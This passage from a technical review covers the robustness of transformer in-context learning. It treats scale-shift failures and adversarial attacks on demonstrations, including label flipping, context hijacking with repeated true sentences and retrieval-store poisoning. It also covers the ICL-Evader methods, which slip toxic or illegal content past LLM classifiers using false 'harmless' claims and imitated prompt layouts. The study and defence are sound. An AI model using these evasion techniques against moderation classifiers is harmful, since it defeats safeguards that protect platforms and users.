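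The second definition is in effect a worst-case test, in which an adversary may choose the rule, the demonstrations and the query as long as the prompt still determines the answer. Least squares passes it. The standard is a harsh one, though. Since ε is fixed and the answers can grow without limit, a predictor that was always within 1% would fail. The experiments measure something milder, the average squared error at each σ. For degree 1 the results were:

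| σ | Transformer | Transformer, as a share of the error from always answering zero | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 0.37 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 0.65 | 0.002 |

Least squares is exact in every row. The last column shows ridge regression with polynomial features and a small fixed penalty, which Naim and colleagues included for comparison.

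If a method predicts with a weighted sum of the labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs, then multiplying the labels by σ multiplies its errors by σ and its squared error by σ². The kernel method follows this rule, and its squared error is about a hundred times larger at σ = 10 than at σ = 1. If the transformer did too, its squared error at σ = 10 would be 0.0009, but the measured value is about 30,000 times that. So the transformer is not running least squares, ridge regression with a fixed penalty or the one-step predictor.

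The paper calls this a "cliff-shaped collapse", a term that best fits the first part of the curve. Relative error rises about a thousandfold between σ = 1 and σ = 2, then climbs more gradually. Even at σ = 10, the network does better than always answering zero, so it still gets some information from the demonstrations. The other five degrees gave similar curves, with errors between 29 and 38 at σ = 10.

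The failure doesn't require large numbers. Naim and colleagues also trained a network on inputs from [0, 1] and tested it on [−1, 0], where the magnitudes are the same, and accuracy again fell sharply. In another experiment, with ten-dimensional inputs and randomly generated neural networks as the rules, relative error rose from 0.23 to 0.79 when the labels grew tenfold. That is weaker evidence, because the network was already inaccurate on familiar tasks and saw at most 100 demonstrations, too few to determine a rule with over a thousand coefficients.

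Uniform pretraining on [−1, 1] assigns zero prior probability to every line outside that range, so the results are compatible with the Bayesian account of in-context learning. But they contradict the stronger claim that the network had learned a general method for fitting lines.

### A ceiling on the output

Naim and colleagues trace the failure to two features of the architecture. The first is the layer normalization at the end of the network. The network represents the query as a vector of 256 numbers, and each layer adds something to it. The final normalization subtracts the average of the 256 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each one by constants set in training. A decoder turns the result into the predicted number.

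Suppose the numbers z₁, …, z_m have mean μ and variance s². Normalization turns each into

(z_i − μ) / √(s² + c)

where c is a tiny positive constant that prevents division by zero. The squares of these m values add up to m·s²/(s² + c), which is less than m. With m = 256, the normalized vector therefore has a length of at most 16, however large the original was. The trained constants can stretch and shift it only by fixed amounts. A continuous decoder then produces outputs within a fixed range, so there is some number B that no prediction can exceed in size, whatever the prompt.

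Every non-constant polynomial eventually exceeds any such bound B, so a network of this design can't achieve distribution-independent learning over an unlimited range of inputs. The normalization steps inside the layers don't impose such a bound, because each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing the vector, and a large value can pass straight through.

The theorem proves that a ceiling exists but doesn't establish how high it is, and a ceiling of a million would not matter here. In practice, the predictions level off at much smaller values. In one degree-1 network with a more elaborate encoder and decoder, predictions settled near −0.39 for very large positive queries and near 0.15 for very large negative ones. These values are well within the range of answers the network gave correctly in training, so something other than the ceiling must be limiting the predictions.

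### Attention on very few positions

The second mechanism is in the attention layers, where the network combines the query with the demonstrations. Ordinary "softmax" attention gives each position j in the prompt a score u_j and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_j = exp(u_j) / Σ_r exp(u_r)

Suppose the highest score is at least Δ above all the others. Each of the other weights is then at most e^(−Δ) times the largest weight, a_max. With n positions, adding up the weights gives

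1 ≤ a_max · (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−Δ))

and therefore

a_max ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−Δ))

Each input and each label has its own position in these networks, so 40 demonstrations and a query take up 81 positions. If the highest attention score exceeds the next highest by 2, the top-scoring position is guaranteed only 8.5% of the attention. That minimum rises to 65% for a gap of 5 and 97% for a gap of 8. As the gap grows, the rest of the prompt has less influence.

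Effective context size summarizes this concentration in one number, 1/Σ a_j². It is 81 when attention is spread evenly over 81 positions and 1 when all of it falls on a single position. Naim and colleagues kept the demonstrations in the training range, drew the query from [−9, 9], and measured an average effective context size of about 1.8 in the first layer of the degree-1 network. Attention split between two positions, with two thirds on one and one third on the other, would give a value of 1.8.

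Large queries tend to widen the gap between attention scores because each score is a product of a vector for the query and a vector for the position. Naim and colleagues analyse a single softmax layer without normalization or position codes. When the query x is very large, the layer's output is close to ax + b, where a depends on the network's weights and the length of the prompt, and the values in the demonstrations affect only b. Some attention heads put almost all their weight on the query, and others on the smallest or largest number in the prompt. To predict a line correctly, the layer has to get the slope from the demonstrations, but their values don't affect the ax term, which matters most when x is large.

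The whole network could still use more than two numbers despite the average of 1.8, because each layer has eight heads that may attend to different positions, and eleven more layers follow. The 1.8 was also measured on shifted queries, whereas the error of 27 comes from shifted coefficients.

### Repairs that failed, and one that worked

If either mechanism were the only cause, removing it should restore accuracy. Naim and colleagues tried this in many ways. The table gives squared errors for degree 1 and, for comparison, the error from always answering zero, which is calculated from the ranges.

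| Network | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.1 |
| Final normalization removed after training | 434 | 1,676 | 1,558 |
| Trained without final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 36.0 |
| Trained with a larger normalization scale | 0.000009 | 0.85 | 38.7 |
| Attention smoothed after training (scores divided by 5) | 0.01 | 0.87 | 32.0 |
| Trained with smoothed attention | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30.4 |
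| Trained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 29.7 |
| Two layers of attention and no other processing layers | under 0.005 | 0.83 | 39.2 |
| No attention and no final normalization | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 41.9 |
| Ridge regression built in | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 4.0 | 44 |

The second row is weak evidence, because the decoder was trained on normalized vectors and then given unnormalized ones. The third row is more informative. A network trained without the ceiling fails at much the same rate, so the ceiling can't be cutting off an otherwise correct answer. Naim and colleagues checked this directly by multiplying all the labels in a prompt by a constant. The predictions grew more slowly than the labels, with or without final normalization.

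Changing the attention didn't help either. Three further attention types gave errors between 28 and 38 at σ = 10. However, these tests all shifted the coefficients, while the evidence for concentrated attention comes from shifted queries. Smoothing might still help when the queries are shifted.

Depth probably explains why the linear-attention result differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, whose one-layer network handles rescaled labels perfectly. In the one-layer formula, the labels appear once, in a sum, so doubling them doubles the output. This no longer holds in a 12-layer network, because the later layers compute their attention scores from vectors that already contain label information.

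The most informative failure is the network with neither attention nor final normalization, which did worse than the standard transformer. It averages an encoding of the demonstrations, much like the simpler network of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz. Neither proposed mechanism is therefore necessary for the collapse, although both may contribute in networks that have them. The failing networks all trained on labels of one size, and nothing in their design relates their response to a label of 7 to their response to a label of 0.7.

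Naim and colleagues tried to make predictions scale with the labels by dividing the labels in each prompt by their own scale and multiplying the prediction by that scale afterwards. This removed the sharp rise in error outside the training range and improved accuracy far from it, but the error on familiar tasks (σ = 1) rose from 0.000009 to 0.10. If the rescaling is exact, the error must then grow as σ² and reach about 10 at σ = 10, which is lower than the 27 without rescaling but still poor.

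The successful repair builds ridge regression into the architecture. A transformer converts the inputs into 16 features without seeing any labels, and a fixed formula then fits the labels to those features. The network's error grows about a hundredfold from σ = 1 to σ = 10, consistent with σ² scaling. The network is robust to label scale because its designers built in the fitting formula. The features have no comparable safeguard against changes in the inputs, and for most uses of in-context learning nobody knows which fitting rule to build in.

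### Wider and heavier-tailed pretraining

A less intrusive remedy is to pretrain on a wider range of tasks. When Naim and colleagues widened the training range of both inputs and coefficients from ±1 to ±10, the error at σ = 10 fell from 27 to 0.49, but the error at σ = 1 rose from 0.000009 to 0.13. A network trained on ±100 had errors above 2,000 throughout, even well inside its training range. Naim and colleagues don't attribute this to the architecture, because the targets had become far larger and more variable while the training procedure stayed the same.

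Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study the shape of the distribution rather than its width. A heavy-tailed distribution makes extreme values less rare than a Gaussian does. They mainly use Student's t-distributions, where a lower number of degrees of freedom ν means heavier tails. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, they bound the error in identifying the right task θ after T demonstrations by a constant times

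ln(1/π(θ)) / T

plus a remainder that depends little on the pretraining distribution. Here π(θ) is the density of the right task in pretraining. This is much like the initial deficit in nats from the Bayesian account.

Under a Gaussian, the deficit (the negative log density) grows with the square of the distance from the centre. For a single coefficient with variance 1, a value of 10 has a deficit of about 51 nats. Under a t-distribution with ν = 3 and the same variance, the deficit is about 9.7 nats, so the main term of the bound needs only a fifth as many demonstrations. Closer to the centre, at a value of 1, the deficit is slightly larger under the t-distribution, at 1.8 nats instead of 1.4.

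Heavy tails have a larger cost in pretraining, because a few extreme tasks can dominate the training set. A second theorem of Azizian and Hasan bounds the gap between the error on the pretraining tasks and the error on new tasks from the same distribution. If the bound is to fail with a probability of only δ, where δ is very small, it includes the factor

δ^(−1/q)

where q is the number of finite moments, which falls as the tails get heavier. With δ = 1/10,000, the factor is 100 for ν = 3 (q = 2) and 2.8 for ν = 10 (q = 9). The rest of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pretraining tasks, so making up the difference would take about 1,300 times as many tasks, if the other constants were equal. This is an upper bound, and the cost in practice may be much smaller.

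Their experiments with trained transformers agree with both predictions. In linear regression with 64 demonstrations and unlimited pretraining tasks, lighter tails gave lower error on tasks near the centre and heavier tails gave lower error on distant ones. With few pretraining tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. Strong dependence between successive items in a sequence also increased the number of tasks needed. For one random process with a long memory, cutting the number of pretraining tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, while the same cut barely changed the error for a process with a shorter memory.

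Heavy-tailed pretraining distributions probably do push the point of failure outwards, and for natural shifts that may be enough. Against an adversary, the benefit depends on the limits stated for the adversary, because one with no limit on scale can choose a more distant task. The theorem about distant tasks describes an ideal predictor, but Naim and colleagues' networks depart from any such ideal once the numbers are large enough, and final normalization caps the output whatever the pretraining distribution.

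### Adjusting the attention temperature

In *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, Demir and Doğan (2025) propose adjusting the attention temperature τ, which needs no retraining. τ divides the attention scores before softmax turns them into weights, so a high temperature spreads attention out and a low one concentrates it. Naim and colleagues tried the same operation, as smoothing, without success, but Demir and Doğan report clear gains.

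Their theory concerns a network with one layer of attention, in a simplified form that keeps the normalization of the weights, applied to linear regression with many dimensions and long prompts. The expected error in this setting is

A/τ² − B/τ + C

where A, B and C depend on the trained weights and on the distributions of inputs, tasks and noise in use. This is a quadratic in 1/τ. If A and B are positive, it is smallest at

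τ = 2A/B

The formula has this shape because the temperature τ in effect divides the whole prediction. A is the average squared prediction at τ = 1, and B is twice the average product of that prediction and the right answer. Adjusting τ therefore corrects a prediction that is too large or too small overall.

When its inputs triple, the one-layer network makes predictions that are nine times too large. Demir and Doğan's formula gives an optimal temperature nine times the original for these inputs. Changing the temperature works because the network's error has a single cause, which one number can correct. Noisier labels also raise the optimal temperature, since they increase A and leave B unchanged.

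The networks and the shift in Naim and colleagues' experiments are different in both respects:

| | Demir and Doğan's theory | Naim and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One layer, simplified softmax | 12 layers, full softmax |
| Effect of temperature | Rescales the prediction | Changes which positions each layer combines |
| Shift | Inputs, tasks or noise | Size of the coefficients |
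| Temperature | Calculated for the shift | Fixed values, all at or above the original |

The one-layer network's predictions already scale with the labels, so changing only the size of the coefficients introduces no error to correct. In the deep network, the same change disturbs every layer, and the output no longer scales with the labels. Flattening the attention doesn't fix this. Naim and colleagues tested only higher temperatures, so their results don't rule out gains from a lower one. The two sets of results are compatible, and adjusting the temperature seems to help only when the network's error is mainly one of scale.

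Demir and Doğan also report gains for two older pretrained language models, GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, on question answering with noisy demonstrations. The exact formula requires knowing the distributions in use, but the paper also relates the best temperature to statistics of the attention scores, which a user with access to the model can measure. An adversary who can change the scale from one prompt to the next would defeat any single temperature setting.

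Adjusting the temperature cannot fix some failures. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse one layer of softmax attention trained on K possible inputs that are orthogonal to one another. To answer a query, the trained layer puts most of its attention on demonstrations whose input matches the query and copies their label. Its accuracy depends on the gap between the matching input's score and those of the other inputs.

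When the new inputs are at right angles to all the training inputs, every attention score is zero. The layer then attends equally to all K inputs and predicts the average label. By Deng and colleagues' formula, its error is (K − 1)/K of the error from always answering zero, or 90% for K = 10. Attention is too diffuse here, whereas Naim and colleagues observed it becoming concentrated. Changing the temperature can't help, because zero divided by any temperature is zero.

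New inputs can have this effect without being so different from the training inputs. If a query points in the average direction of the training inputs, the formula again gives equal scores, even though that direction is a mixture of familiar ones. Small departures from the training inputs do little harm. Someone who knew the training inputs could calculate the harmful direction by hand, but a random shift of the same size would be very unlikely to hit it.

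### From small networks to language models

Each of Naim and colleagues' networks has an estimated total of fewer than 10 million weights, based on the usual formula for its design, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. The small networks were also trained on only one family of rules, with numbers in one narrow range. A language model's pretraining text contains prices, populations and distances in many units, so a tenfold change of scale may be familiar to it even if the change is entirely new to the small networks.

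The ceiling on the output works differently in a language model. The regression network reads its answer off one normalized vector as a single number, so the size of that number is limited. A language model writes 1,300 as a short series of symbols, so a limit on each symbol's score restricts how certain the model can be of each choice, but not how large a number it can write. Concentrated attention could carry over more directly, because many language models also use softmax attention, but we can't predict from experiments with polynomials which texts would cause it.

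The results apply more closely to the small transformers that people now train on synthetic data and use as ready-made predictors, for instance for tabular data. Naim and colleagues modelled their ten-dimensional experiment on one of these systems.

The small networks are relevant to language models mainly as a counterexample, showing that a model can have near-perfect accuracy on familiar tasks without having learned a general method, even when the prompt determines the answer. A claim that a language model has learned such a method therefore needs evidence from testing that model on unfamiliar prompts. Among these studies, Demir and Doğan's tests on GPT-2 and Llama2-7B come closest to providing this evidence, but they use noisy demonstrations rather than adversarial ones.

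## How altered demonstrations change the answer

Naim and colleagues used only unaltered demonstrations, and their networks failed because the whole task was unfamiliar. An adversary who can edit the prompt can hijack a model even on a familiar task by changing the inputs or labels of a few demonstrations, without changing the rule.

### Why one demonstration is enough

Anwar and colleagues proved that one altered demonstration can make a trained one-layer linear-attention network output any number at all. The result follows from the one-step predictor, which we can write as

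ŷ = (γ/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x_query)

Each demonstration adds one term to the sum, and nothing limits the size of a term. Suppose the adversary wants the output y_bad and replaces one demonstration with the pair (x_adv, y_adv). The terms from the other demonstrations add up to some number S, which the adversary can calculate. The output then equals y_bad exactly when

y_adv (x_adv·x_query) = (N/γ)·y_bad − S

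The adversary can satisfy this equation in two easy ways. They can take an ordinary input as x_adv and divide both sides by x_adv·x_query to find the label. This works unless x_adv is perpendicular to the query, which has probability zero for a random Gaussian input. Alternatively, they can fix any nonzero label and choose an input parallel to the query, scaled to satisfy the equation.

The theorem assumes noiseless training tasks and a suitable starting point for training. Under these conditions, the network keeps this form throughout training and only the constants change, so more training doesn't remove the weakness. However, the adversary needs to know the weights, the query and the other demonstrations.

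Ordinary least squares shares this weakness with transformers. Its prediction is also linear in the labels, and Anwar and colleagues note that one label can control it in the same way. Neither method has a step that identifies and discards outliers.

### How large the changes have to be

The theorem sets no limit on how strange the altered demonstration may look. To see what a limit would do, take d = 20, N = 40 and no noise, where γ is about 0.66 and γ/N is 1/61. If the adversary changes each label y_i by δ_i, the prediction changes by

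(1/61) Σ δ_i (x_i·x_query)

Moving the answer by 5 therefore takes a weighted total of 5 × 61 = 305. The inner product of a demonstration's input with the query has a typical size of √20, or about 4.5, and honest labels have a standard deviation of 4.5 too. The adversary can spread the total of 305 over as many labels as they like:

| Labels changed | Size of each change | In standard deviations of an honest label |
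|---|---|---|
| One, with a typical inner product | 68 | 15 |
| One, with the largest inner product of the 40 | 28 | 6 |
| Ten, with typical inner products | 7 | 1.5 |
| The ten with the largest inner products | 4 | 0.9 |
| All 40, each in proportion to its inner product | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Many small changes are much harder to spot than one large one. A filter that rejects labels more than three standard deviations from zero would almost certainly catch the change of 68. If there were instead ten changes of 7, it would catch fewer than one on average. Limiting the size of each change is therefore weak protection unless the number of changes is also limited.

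Least squares is exact on unaltered prompts of this kind, but it is easier to hijack through a single label than the one-step predictor. A typical label has a weight of about 0.16 in the least-squares prediction, compared with 0.07 in the one-step prediction, so changing that label by about 31 moves the least-squares answer by 5. An accurate method has to use the information in each label, which also gives each false label more influence.

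### Whether the prompt still determines the answer

Without noise, a careful enough solver could recover the true β under every attack in the table except the last. Suppose the adversary alters k of the 40 demonstrations. The true β still fits the other 40 − k exactly. Any other rule that fits as many demonstrations must fit at least 40 − 2k unaltered ones, and 20 unaltered demonstrations are enough to determine β. So the prompt still has one right answer for k up to 10.

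Finding that answer is hard, because trying every way to leave out ten of the 40 demonstrations means fitting about 848 million subsets. Efficient methods for regression with corrupted data exist, but Anwar and colleagues point out that most of the progress on them came only in the last decade. Label noise makes the problem even harder, because unaltered pairs no longer fit exactly and small alterations can be mistaken for noise.

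In the noiseless setting, a network that follows ten altered labels has made a mistake, because the adversary has not changed the task. If the adversary alters 20 or more, the altered pairs can all fit a different rule, and the prompt then no longer shows which rule was the original.

### Attacks on deeper networks

Anwar and colleagues also attacked transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, for which no formula gives the right alteration. They mainly used eight-layer networks with 6.4 million weights, trained the way Garg and colleagues trained theirs, with 40 demonstrations of 20-dimensional inputs. They picked a fixed number of demonstrations at random, set the values under attack to zero, and then took 100 gradient-descent steps on those values to bring the output closer to the answer that a different linear rule, at right angles to the true one, would give.

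Altering the input of a single demonstration was enough to bring the output very close to the adversary's target. An adversary who altered only labels generally had to change several demonstrations. Changing both the input and the label worked slightly better than changing inputs alone, mostly when the adversary could alter only one demonstration. These results are averages across 1,000 prompts and three networks trained from different random seeds.

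The one-step predictor suggests why it is easier to change the answer by altering inputs than by altering labels. To move its answer by 5, one input with a typical label must shift by about 3.4 standard deviations in each of its 20 coordinates, whereas one label must shift by 15 standard deviations because it is a single number.

Attacks on labels may have done worse partly because the search missed effective changes. Anwar and colleagues ran a similar gradient attack on least squares, and changing one label again did much worse than changing one input within the fixed number of steps. But algebra shows that changing one label in least squares can always hit the target exactly, so the search had not reached the solution. A failed attack on a transformer's labels is therefore only weak evidence that no successful attack exists.

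Adding layers, from 2 up to 16, did not consistently make the networks more robust. Longer prompts helped if the adversary could alter a fixed number of demonstrations, but not if they could alter a fixed proportion. Prompt length affects the one-step predictor in much the same way. With 80 demonstrations instead of 40, the total needed to move the answer by 5 rises from 305 to 505. But an adversary who controls a quarter of the prompt can then change 20 labels instead of 10, and the change needed per label falls slightly, from 6.8 to 5.6.

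### Training against the attack

Adversarial training teaches a network to answer correctly despite attacks made during training. Anwar and colleagues altered one or three demonstrations in each training prompt, using five gradient steps to find each alteration. They trained some networks this way from the start, for 500,000 steps, and gave others 500,000 ordinary steps followed by 100,000 adversarial ones. The two schedules worked about equally well, so the second, which takes less compute, seems sufficient here.

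Networks trained against three altered inputs were also much harder to hijack with seven. Training against altered inputs protected well against attacks on the input and label together, but only modestly against attacks on the label alone. This is unsurprising, since 20 of the 21 numbers in a demonstration belong to the input. Training against altered labels improved resistance to altered labels, particularly with three per prompt, but helped only modestly against altered inputs.

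Training against altered labels also moderately reduced accuracy on unaltered prompts, while training against altered inputs reduced it only slightly. The networks must have learned something other than the one-step predictor or least squares, because no method that is linear in the labels can resist a large enough false label. Anwar and colleagues did not establish what the networks learned instead.

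The gains hold against a 100-step gradient search, but a better search might find alterations that this one missed. Other defences against altered inputs have looked sound until someone tried a stronger attack. The result is still encouraging because, in linear regression, the prompt retains enough information to recover from seven alterations, and the networks evidently learned to use some of it.

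### Attacks made for another network

An adversary who can't see a model's weights might build the attack on a similar model and hope that it carries over. Anwar and colleagues found that attacks carried over well between small transformers, with three or six layers, even when the two networks came from different random seeds. Attacks carried over poorly between larger transformers, although these shared an architecture and training recipe and did about equally well on ordinary prompts.

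Alterations calculated from the one-step formula made trained one-layer networks give almost exactly the answer the attacker wanted. On the GPT-2-style networks, the alterations caused large errors but did not produce the intended answer. Keeping the weights secret may therefore hinder an attacker who wants a specific answer, but it gives little protection against one who will accept any wrong answer.

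The predictions of the larger transformers and of least squares drifted apart as the attack's target moved further from the true answer. If the transformers were running least squares, an attack on one would work on the other. For altered inputs, the gap was much larger when the attack was built on a transformer than when it was built on least squares, which suggests that transformers share the weaknesses of least squares and have others of their own. This agrees with what Naim and colleagues found by rescaling the coefficients. The poor transfer of attacks between seeds also indicates that two networks with the same test score can have learned different methods, though it doesn't identify those methods.

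### Misleading with true statements

The alterations so far make at least one demonstration false. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, study an attack that uses only true statements. They asked GPT-2 models for a tennis player's best sport after repeating a true sentence that the player was bad at basketball. With enough copies of the sentence, the models answered "basketball". The 12-layer model needed two copies, the 24-layer model eight, and the 36-layer model eleven. Deeper models also needed more copies on average across four types of question.

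The theory uses points in place of words. A flat boundary through the origin divides the points into two classes, and each prompt has its own boundary. These boundaries cluster around a common direction that the network can learn in pretraining, so it can often classify a query without demonstrations. The adversary moves a copy of the query straight to the boundary, gives it the label of the other side, and repeats this demonstration many times. The label counts as true because the point could lie very slightly across the boundary.

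When a prompt repeats a mislabelled demonstration, each copy pushes a linear-attention network equally towards the wrong label. The push is strong because the demonstration's input vector points in nearly the same direction as the query's. An ideal reasoner would learn only from the first copy. Li and colleagues show that a well-trained network with L layers performs L steps of gradient descent, with step sizes suited to its depth. Deeper networks take smaller steps, and the repeated demonstration disturbs them less.

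This may not conflict with Anwar and colleagues' finding that depth gives no benefit, because the two adversaries differ. In Li and colleagues' theory, the adversary can only repeat one correctly labelled point, while Anwar and colleagues' adversary can write any numbers and search for the most effective ones. Extra depth could easily help against the first adversary but not the second. The GPT-2 results are weaker evidence about depth than they look, because the deeper models also have more weights in each layer.

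### What adversarial pretraining secures

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that adversarial training during pretraining can protect a model on tasks it is given later, for one family of tasks and one kind of attack. Such protection would be useful because a firm can't retrain its model against attacks for every new task. In the proof, the adversary moves only the query, by a limited distance, and the demonstrations are clean in both pretraining and use.

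Each task has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input consists of d features, each with its own mean and variance once multiplied by the label. These means and variances are the same for every task, but each task has its own random rotation, which determines the directions in which the features lie. The model has to work out these directions from the demonstrations.

An adversary can exploit a classifier's reliance on small, steady features. In an example with two features, the first is large but erratic, with mean 2 and variance 4, and the second is small but steady, with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. On unaltered queries, the best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so the first gets a weight of 0.5 and the second gets 20. The classifier therefore relies mostly on the second feature, and an adversary can change that feature's average value from +0.2 to −0.2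 by moving the query by only 0.4.

The best classifier under attack instead uses the weights

μ_i / (λ_i + τ)

where μ_i is the feature's mean, λ_i its variance, and τ a penalty that grows with the distance the adversary may move the query. For a distance of about 0.45 in this example, τ is 1. The normal distribution then gives these error rates:

| Classifier | Weights | Error on honest queries | Error under attack |
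|---|---|---|---|
| Best for honest queries | 0.5 and 20 | 1.3% | 96% |
| Best under attack | 0.4 and 0.2 | 15% | 21% |

As in ridge regression, the penalty keeps the weights small, so a small change to the query can't change the result much. But the robust classifier makes over ten times as many errors on unaltered queries. Kumano proves that, under mild conditions, some loss of accuracy on these queries remains even with unlimited pretraining tasks and demonstrations.

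The main theorem concerns linear-attention networks with at least r layers, where r is roughly the number of different variances among the features that carry information (two in the example). If such a network reaches the lowest adversarial training loss, its error under attack exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

1/√T + 1/N

with high probability, where T is the number of pretraining tasks and N the number of demonstrations. The gap closes only if both numbers grow. Ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed gap whenever r is at least 2, however much data the network gets. So the failure of the ordinary network is due to its training objective, and more tasks of the same kind won't cure it.

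The theorem also requires the adversary's maximum distance to be smaller than the length of the vector of means. Otherwise, the adversary could erase the difference between the classes. One demonstration can be enough to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error on unaltered queries, but reaching the same margin on attacked queries requires a number of demonstrations that grows with √d.

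An earlier 2026 paper by Kumano and co-authors gave a weaker guarantee. It covered one-layer networks and only two feature sizes, and it bounded the average margin, meaning the average amount by which a prediction falls on the correct side of the decision boundary. A classifier can have a good average margin and still make many errors. For example, a classifier with a margin of +10 on 40% of queries and −1 on the rest has an average margin of 3.4 but is wrong 60% of the time.

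Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention to sort photographs into two classes, and tested them on classes that had not appeared in training. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% under attack and fell from 77.4% to 67.0% on clean images. These experiments used data and attention that the theorem doesn't cover, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on the data being Gaussian.

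None of this protects against hijacking, because the network learns the rotation from the demonstrations and the theorem assumes they are genuine. The theorem also covers only new rotations of one set of features, a much narrower meaning of "unseen task" than a language model user would have in mind. A firm that retrieves demonstrations from a store that customers can write to would need the kind of defence that Anwar and colleagues trained, which has no comparable guarantee.

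### Attacks on language models

The adversary has different options when the demonstrations are text. In a two-class task, it can flip a label but can't make it 15 standard deviations too large, as it could with a numerical label. It can also change the input in many ways that a reader would hardly notice.

In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) compared seven attacks on the 2023 model LLaMA-2-7B, using six text-classification datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt. Some prompts had randomly chosen demonstrations, and in others a search program retrieved the examples most similar to the query. The table gives the share of the model's normal accuracy that each attack removed, averaged over the datasets. The retrieved column is for SBERT, a program that matches texts by meaning.

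| What the attack alters | Random demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Query, mainly through typos | 54% | 50% |
| Query, through words of similar meaning | 56% | 52% |
| Query, through words that fit the context | 68% | 63% |
| Wording of the demonstrations | 24% | 31% |
| Labels of the demonstrations | 89% | 91% |
| Labels, in a second version of the attack | 60% | 55% |
| Half the stored examples, replaced with unrelated ones | 4% | 6% |

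Retrieval made attacks on the query somewhat less effective, presumably because similar examples help the model read a garbled query. But attacks that changed the wording of the demonstrations became more effective, because the model relied more on the demonstrations. A third method, which compares the model's output for the query with stored outputs for known examples, lost 77% of its accuracy to such changes.

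The label results are the most informative about in-context learning. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, the stronger label attack reduced accuracy from 93% to about 7% with random demonstrations, and from 95% to 0.3% with retrieved ones. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have been using the false labels to be wrong this consistently. The attack therefore succeeded because the model learned from its demonstrations. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how many labels the adversary changed, because a prompt with every label reversed describes the reverse task.

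In the last row, replacing half the stored examples with irrelevant ones reduced accuracy by only 4 to 6%. Accidental changes like this might do little harm, so a firm that tested its system with random irrelevant examples would learn almost nothing about attacks.

Yu and colleagues also tried attacks built for one model on other models, using RTE, a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Most attacks succeeded 15 to 40% of the time on models of similar size, but those that changed the wording of the demonstrations did not transfer. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 was only about 6 percentage points less vulnerable than the 13-billion-parameter version, despite being more than five times as large.

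Yu and colleagues' defence adds altered, correctly labelled copies of the stored examples for the search to retrieve. With SBERT on RTE, the average loss from the three query attacks fell from 88% to 59%, with hardly any change in normal accuracy. Training the model on altered examples gave a similar loss of 60%. But the altered copies came from the same three attacks used in the test, and the defence does not address false labels.

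### Queries that evade a classifier

A user who writes only the query can still seriously mislead the model. *ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that flag toxic comments, adverts for illegal goods or negative reviews. The adversary can't see the prompt or the weights, or test anything on the model beforehand. One attack adds sentences to the query claiming that the text is harmless. Another imitates the layout of a prompt, so that the offending text looks like an already labelled demonstration and a harmless text looks like the query.

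The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off the share of offending texts that the classifier caught:

| Texts to catch | False claim, Llama 3.1 8B | False claim, DeepSeek V3.1 | Imitated layout, Llama 3.1 8B | Imitated layout, DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69 | 8 | 88 | 82 |
| Illegal promotion | 79 | 60 | 96 | 75 |
| Negative reviews | 95 | 20 | 95 | 88 |

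With the imitated layout, Llama 3.1 8B caught none of the offending texts in any of the three tasks, even though its prompt contained 32 honest demonstrations. The much larger DeepSeek V3.1 resisted false claims far better in two of the tasks but was nearly as vulnerable to the imitated layout. That attack can work even if the model understands the rule, because the model may apply it correctly to the harmless text at the end, which it mistakes for the query. It isn't clear that more demonstrations would prevent that mistake.

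Older attacks based on typos and synonyms had success rates of at most a few percent under the same restrictions. Two of them, TextBugger and TextFooler, removed over half of the model's accuracy in the first two rows of Yu and colleagues' table. The models and tasks differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from access to the model's responses. These methods try many edits and check how the model responds, which He and colleagues ruled out. A reported success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the adversary could query the model.

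The defences weakened the attacks with a fairly small loss of accuracy. Adding correctly labelled demonstrations of the attack cut the success rate of false claims about toxic comments from 62% to 5% and lowered accuracy by 2.4%. Varying the markers that separate the parts of the prompt removed up to 99% of the effect of attacks that imitate the prompt's layout. A combined defence weakened all the attacks and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. An adversary who knows about these defences could design attacks to avoid them, so the figures are best read as measuring protection against this set of attacks only.

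Current models may look much steadier than this because their overall accuracy can stay nearly constant while individual answers change. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt changes GPT-5.5's overall accuracy on benchmarks by at most 0.9%, but some answers go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. These changes in answers tend to increase with the length of the added text. The text wasn't chosen to cause harm, but an adversary could search for text that turns right answers into wrong ones.

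### Flipped labels in 21 models

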